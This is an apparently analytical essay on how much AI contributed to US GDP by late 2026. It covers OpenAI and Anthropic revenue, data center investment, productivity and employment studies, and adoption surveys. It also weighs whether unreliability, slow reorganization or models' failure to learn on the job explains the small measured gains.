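When Patel asked in 2023 what percentage of GDP AI would be by 2030, he could have meant AI companies' sales, spending on building AI, or the extra output from using it. By late 2026, sales and spending had grown enormously, but economists could find only faint signs of the extra output.

### Sales

At the time of the interview, OpenAI was projecting revenue of $1 billion for 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its rival Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the same quarter, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

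The latest figures are run rates, which extend a recent pace of sales to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they come to $131 billion, about 0.4 percent of a US GDP of roughly $34 trillion. The revenue OpenAI was projecting in 2023 was less than 0.004 percent of GDP. The $131 billion includes sales outside the United States and leaves out Google and every other AI company.

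Revenue growth has been uneven. OpenAI's revenue run rate had not changed in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, so use of its products may still have grown. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing with the US securities regulator that growth may slow sharply.

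Customers evidently find models worth paying for even though they can't fully trust them, but sales are a poor measure of how much more work gets done.

### Investment

Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, examined how the economy would differ without this boom. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use for forecasting.

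Furman counted only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that imports made up 75 percent of it overall and close to 90 percent of the spending on computers. Imports don't add to US GDP, so spending on American production came to only about 0.3 percent of GDP. With knock-on effects included, such as higher interest rates that discourage homebuilding, the model puts GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the buildout.

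The stock market boom that accompanied the buildout had about as much effect as the buildout itself, since people spend more when their shares gain value. Together, they raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman calls this the result of one model and "not the definitive truth". He also left out any productivity gain from using AI, which he believes has begun, though he describes the signs as debatable and small.

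Other estimates of AI's contribution are much larger, often because they express AI investment as a share of economic growth. In a hypothetical year when GDP grows by 2 percent and AI investment rises by 1 percent of GDP, an analyst could say that AI accounted for half of growth. But if three quarters of the equipment was imported, AI investment added only 0.25 percentage points, or an eighth of growth. AI's net effect could be smaller still, because some of the workers and money would otherwise have gone into other projects.

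Both adjustments matter in practice. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment to GDP growth, then adjusted for trade. The total was meaningful from 2025 through early 2026, but imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they rose sharply. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers had fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, though some of that decline may be unrelated to AI.

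These figures are weak evidence of whether people can trust a model's output. Companies base their spending on what they expect to sell. Anthropic, for instance, reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about eleven times its yearly run rate. Nearly all of that is for computing capacity and related infrastructure.

### Productivity and jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper dated 12 November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed data on investment, AI companies' revenue, adoption and prices, as well as research on jobs and productivity. They concluded that AI's effects on total productivity growth "appear to be small so far". US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to changes that came before generative AI.

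They found small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it provides little information about models released in the second half of the year.

Soto and colleagues compared productivity growth in industries that can use AI heavily, such as finance, information and professional services, with growth in industries such as construction and hospitality. If AI is raising productivity, it should grow faster in the first group. It appeared to, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady over time, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

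Highfill and Samuels (2026), at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, got a more positive result in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Using their main model, they found evidence that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs industries need, though the evidence from an alternative model was less robust.

Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7 percent said there was no change, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The survey misses people a firm would have hired without AI, unless the firm counts them as a decrease. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young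 workers mainly through slower hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of the wider research, describes the evidence on jobs as inconclusive.

### How much people use AI at work

Carollo and colleagues write that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. Such limited use makes small effects less surprising.

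The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Figures before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the bureau then asked only whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services.

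Other surveys give higher rates because they cover different firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but its data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

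Firms that have adopted AI tend to use it in only part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Census Bureau survey responses from about 117,000 businesses and found that 57 percent of those using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10 percent of the businesses the bureau contacted responded, so the results could be biased if keen AI users were more or less likely to respond.

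Hours are more informative than adoption rates. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43 percent of US workers used AI on the job in early 2026, but that they spent just 5.2 percent of all work hours using it, according to TechInformed. A rough formula shows what this means for productivity:

gain in output per hour = share of hours spent using AI × extra output in those hours

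If AI makes people 20 percent more productive while they use it, after subtracting time spent checking its output, total output per hour rises by about 1 percent (0.052 × 0.20). A gain of that size, spread over several years, is hard to tell apart from normal fluctuations in productivity. If more reliable models made most checks unnecessary and doubled the benefit to 40 percent, the total gain would be about 2 percent. Using today's models for twice as many hours would produce the same gain.

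So low use can largely explain why the measured effect is small, whatever the models' error rate. But workers might use AI for more hours if they trusted it more. The formula also assumes that a person is present, while agents that worked reliably without supervision could add output without taking up anyone's time.

### Evidence that unreliability is the cause

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study of more than 80,000 Claude users by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic. Unreliability was the concern that participants raised most often. Because the participants were all Claude users, the study leaves out people who had never tried AI, and probably most of those who had given up on it because of its mistakes.

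A concern can be common without causing large losses. Someone who spends ten seconds confirming a date may complain about made-up facts as readily as a lawyer who loses an afternoon to them. The participants were also still using Claude, so the mistakes had presumably not outweighed the benefits for most of them.

Official data on firms that avoid AI point elsewhere. The Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months to give their reasons, and let them choose more than one. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports these answers for that state:

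| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to the business | About 63 percent |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | About 22 percent |
| Privacy or security concerns | About 22 percent |
| Cost | About 7 percent |
| Lack of skilled workers | About 6 percent |

*How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, reports that North Carolina is close to the national average on AI use and that 56.2 percent of US firms had no plans to use AI. It does not mention unreliable output as a reason for having no plans. Some firms that answered that AI was not applicable may have been thinking of unreliability, for example because a mistake in their work could injure someone, but a roofing company could give the same answer because a chatbot can't repair a roof.

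These firms are poorly placed to judge how reliable AI is, since many have never used it. A better survey would ask firms that use AI how many hours their staff spend checking its output, and what work they would give it if checking were unnecessary.

### Slow adoption and reorganization

Many economists think companies just need more time. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) attributes the mostly muted effects on productivity and jobs to low usage, and recommends tracking how deeply firms use AI. Soto and colleagues point out that earlier technologies of this kind took years to raise measured productivity, and that fitting AI into a firm's systems is often costly. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that gains on single tasks do not automatically carry over to whole firms, and that complementary investments matter enormously.

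For example, suppose a programmer writes code 10 percent faster, but finished code has to wait a week for an already overloaded security team. The company releases its software no sooner, even if the code is perfect.

If slow reorganization were the main limit, firms that had changed how they work would already be getting much more from the same models than firms that hadn't. Productivity would rise with the number of years since a firm adopted AI and would not jump when a more reliable model came out. If unreliability were the main limit, reorganized firms would still be spending heavily on reviewers. The gains would appear first in work that is easy to check and would grow soon after models became more reliable.

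Some evidence supports the reorganization account. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better commercially. However, successful firms may just have more money to spend on AI. The NC Department of Commerce also reports that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it, as one would expect early in a slow transition.

The two causes overlap, because a company can't remove the review step from a process while the output still needs checking for errors. Some of what looks like slow reorganization may be a sensible response to unreliable models.

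### Models that do not learn on the job

Patel has a different explanation. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build context and learn from their own mistakes, while a model does not improve over months on the job as an employee would. Its user can rewrite the instructions, but that is a poor substitute for practice. He also doubts that slow adoption explains much. He thinks companies would very quickly take on AI workers that were as capable as people, since a model is easier to bring into a firm than a new employee.

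On this account, AI should do best on short, self-contained tasks and compare worst with employees who have been in a job for years. An experiment could give a model and a new employee the same work and feedback for six months. If the model started ahead and the employee overtook it, the model's inability to learn would be a serious limit, even if it had made few mistakes at the start.

Unreliability would instead show up as errors that supervisors couldn't predict, starting on the first day. In practice, it can be hard to separate from a failure to learn from corrections. A model that repeats a mistake after a correction needs checking indefinitely, and Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs fits both explanations. If models generalize much worse than people, as he said in 2025, that could also help explain why models learn so little from a few corrections.

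### Gains that official statistics miss

AI may also be adding more to the economy than the statistics capture. Highfill and Samuels note that the US national accounts have no line for AI. In its summary of their work, *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) asks whether economic statistics need a fundamental change.

Output is particularly hard to measure in service industries because statisticians often infer it from revenue, as Soto and colleagues explain. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts and charges half as much for each, its revenue stays the same. Statisticians will see no increase in output unless they correctly record the fall in price. They may also miss the value of new procedures and training that a firm develops for its own use.

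Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If mismeasurement were the main explanation, people inside firms would be seeing large gains that did not appear in GDP. Executives can misjudge productivity too, but their answers do not depend on how the BEA measures prices. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the following three years.
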